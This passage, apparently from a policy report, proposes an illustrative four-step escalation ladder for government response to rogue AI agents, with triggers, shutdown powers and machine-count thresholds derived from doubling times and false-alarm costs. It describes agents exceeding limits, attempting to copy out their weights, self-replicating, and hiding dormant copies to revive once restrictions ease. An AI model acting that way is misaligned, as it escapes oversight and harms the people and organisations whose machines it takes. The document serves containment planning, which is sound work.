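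Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 because of the harm a false positive would do. Even a trigger that fired wrongly on only one day in 10,000 would black out the country about once every 27 years. Gruetzemacher also demands extremely high confidence before ordering such a shutdown. This is harder to reconcile with the cost-loss rule, under which a 2 percent chance of permanent loss of control would be enough if that loss were 50 times as bad as the shutdown. A better reason for caution is that nobody can tell a 2 percent chance from a 0.02 percent chance for an event without precedent, while a blackout would almost certainly kill people.

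Each step against a hostile system stays in force until officials verify that the threat is gone, which they may never be able to do. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides dormant copies on consumer devices and revives itself when the news reports that restrictions have eased. No search could completely rule out such copies, so a rule that requires proof could keep an emergency going for as long as the American aviation alert lasted.

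### Emergency powers

The observatory's researchers want governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services. Gruetzemacher similarly proposes a national authority that could order AI systems to shut down across whole sectors. The observatory's counts of posts on X are weak support for using such a power. A better argument for having one is that it saves time. A government that has to negotiate with a company or look for a law that might apply responds more slowly, so it has to raise the alarm on weaker evidence.

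The main objection is that shutdown orders could discourage reporting. A developer that expects a report to get its product shut down has a reason to hold back information, as Guinea's health ministry did over Ebola. Hoefer notes that a candid account of a failure could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The EU's code partly addresses this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Governments could also restrict shutdown orders to a short list of events and make each one expire within days, which would limit their use for political ends.

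### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder is an illustration. No government or company has adopted it, and most of its numbers are invented.

| Step | Trigger | Action | Owner | Stand-down rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Stop** | An agent breaks its limits on a real system | Stop the runs, keep the logs, warn anyone affected | Developer's duty officer | An outside tester finds the gap closed |
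| **2. Inquire** | More than 300 reported incidents in a month, or more than 20 that score 7 or higher | Compare the reports with developers' logs | National AI institute | 30 days, unless the count stays high |
| **3. Warn** | Agents from two developers break into outside organisations within six months, or one agent tries to copy its weights out | Pause similar runs until their isolation passes a test; tell network defenders what to look for | National cyber agency | 14 days, unless the agency publishes new evidence |
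| **4. Contain** | Investigators confirm a self-sustaining copy, or rogue agents control 625 outside machines | Disconnect and clean machines, suspend the model's service, bring in other countries | A minister | Suspension lapses after 7 days unless the minister renews it; the step ends after 28 days with no new machine affected |

An event enters at the step whose trigger it meets. A confirmed copy goes directly to step 4, so it can't stall at a middle level, as critics feared events would under a traffic-light system for WHO. The duty officer at step 1 needs the authority to stop runs without permission, because a warning can stall on its way up, as one did at OpenAI.

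The trigger for step 2 is deliberately sensitive. It is set at 300 incidents, about one standard deviation above the observatory's earlier monthly average for 2026, and July's count would have just exceeded it. Chance alone would set it off roughly twice a year, which is tolerable for a step that takes few resources. The institute would have to recalculate the threshold as more people use agents.

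The 28 days at step 4 also follow from the growth rate. If the number of affected machines doubles every 3.5 days, it doubles eight times in 28 days, so a single active copy that investigators had missed would have spread to about 256 machines. Investigators would probably notice that many, but they would not notice a dormant copy, so they should keep looking for one after the emergency ends.

If the ladder had been in use in 2026, it would have stopped OpenAI's runs in late May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. It would have reached step 3 at the end of July, when Anthropic disclosed its own cases, and would never have reached step 4. This test favors the ladder because the triggers were easy to choose with the incidents already known.

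### How the doubling time moves the threshold

The figure of 625 machines comes from the lead-time rule that the Ebola epidemic illustrates. Suppose that responders can clean 10,000 machines at once, that they need 14 days to get ready, and that the number of affected machines doubles every 3.5 days. There are four doublings in 14 days, so the number grows 16-fold, and escalation must come by

10,000 / 2^(14/3.5) = 10,000 / 16 = 625 machines.

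| Doubling time | Growth in 14 days | Escalate by, with a 14-day response | Escalate by, with a 7-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 day** | 16,384-fold | less than 1 machine | 78 |
| **2 days** | 128-fold | 78 | 884 |
| **3.5 days** | 16-fold | 625 | 2,500 |
| **7 days** | 4-fold | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| **14 days** | 2-fold | 5,000 | 7,071 |

An attempt to copy weights belongs at step 3, before any copy exists outside, because of the result for daily doubling. Halving the response time helps more when growth is faster, and it is the main benefit that emergency powers could provide.

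Nobody will know the doubling time in the first days. If two days and seven days seem equally likely, planning for the faster growth means escalating at 78 machines. That would cause more false alarms than escalating at 1,289, the average of the thresholds for the two doubling times. But if the true doubling time is two days, 1,289 machines would become about 165,000 by the time responders are ready.

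The threshold of 625 also includes affected machines that investigators haven't found. If they find one in five, they should escalate at 125 known machines. Reporting delays on top of the 14 days also lower the threshold. A 24-hour reporting deadline, used in full, reduces it from 625 to about 510, a 72-hour deadline to 345, and a five-day deadline to about 230.

A damage threshold does much worse. If each affected machine means a loss of $10,000 (an invented figure), damage reaches $100 million at 10,000 machines, 14 days after the last safe moment to escalate. It reaches the playbook's $1.4 billion at 140,000 machines, 27 days after that moment.

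### What a false alarm would cost

The costs below are also invented, but they show how much more evidence the upper steps need.

| Step | Cost of a false alarm | Loss that a timely alarm avoids | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Stop** | $50,000 in lost test time and staff work | $5 million | 1% |
| **2. Inquire** | $100,000 in analysts' time | $10 million | 1% |
| **3. Warn** | $50 million in paused tests and searches at many organisations | $1 billion | 5% |
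| **4. Contain** | $2 billion from a suspended service and disconnected machines | $20 billion | 10% |

A confirmed copy should easily exceed 10 percent, unless the confirmation is wrong. A second laboratory could check the confirmation in a day. At a doubling time of 3.5 days, the number of machines would grow by 22 percent during that day, which is acceptable if it avoids a $2 billion mistake. If the number doubled every day, the minister might have to act on the first result.

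The count of 625 machines is more likely to cause false alarms, because criminals often control hijacked networks of that size. If rogue agents ran only one such network in 50, a minister who acted on size alone would have a 2 percent chance of being right. Investigators therefore need some evidence that agents are running the machines without a human's instruction, such as recovered logs or a match with a developer's records.

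At step 1, the developer pays the full $50,000 cost of a false alarm, but most of the $5 million loss may fall on outsiders. If the developer expects to bear only $500,000 of that loss, stopping the run makes financial sense only when the probability exceeds 10 percent, ten times the right threshold of 1 percent. Gomez and colleagues similarly conclude that developers see most hazards first but have the least incentive to report them. Making developers liable for the harm their agents do to others would bring their threshold closer to 1 percent, as would a legal duty to stop and report.
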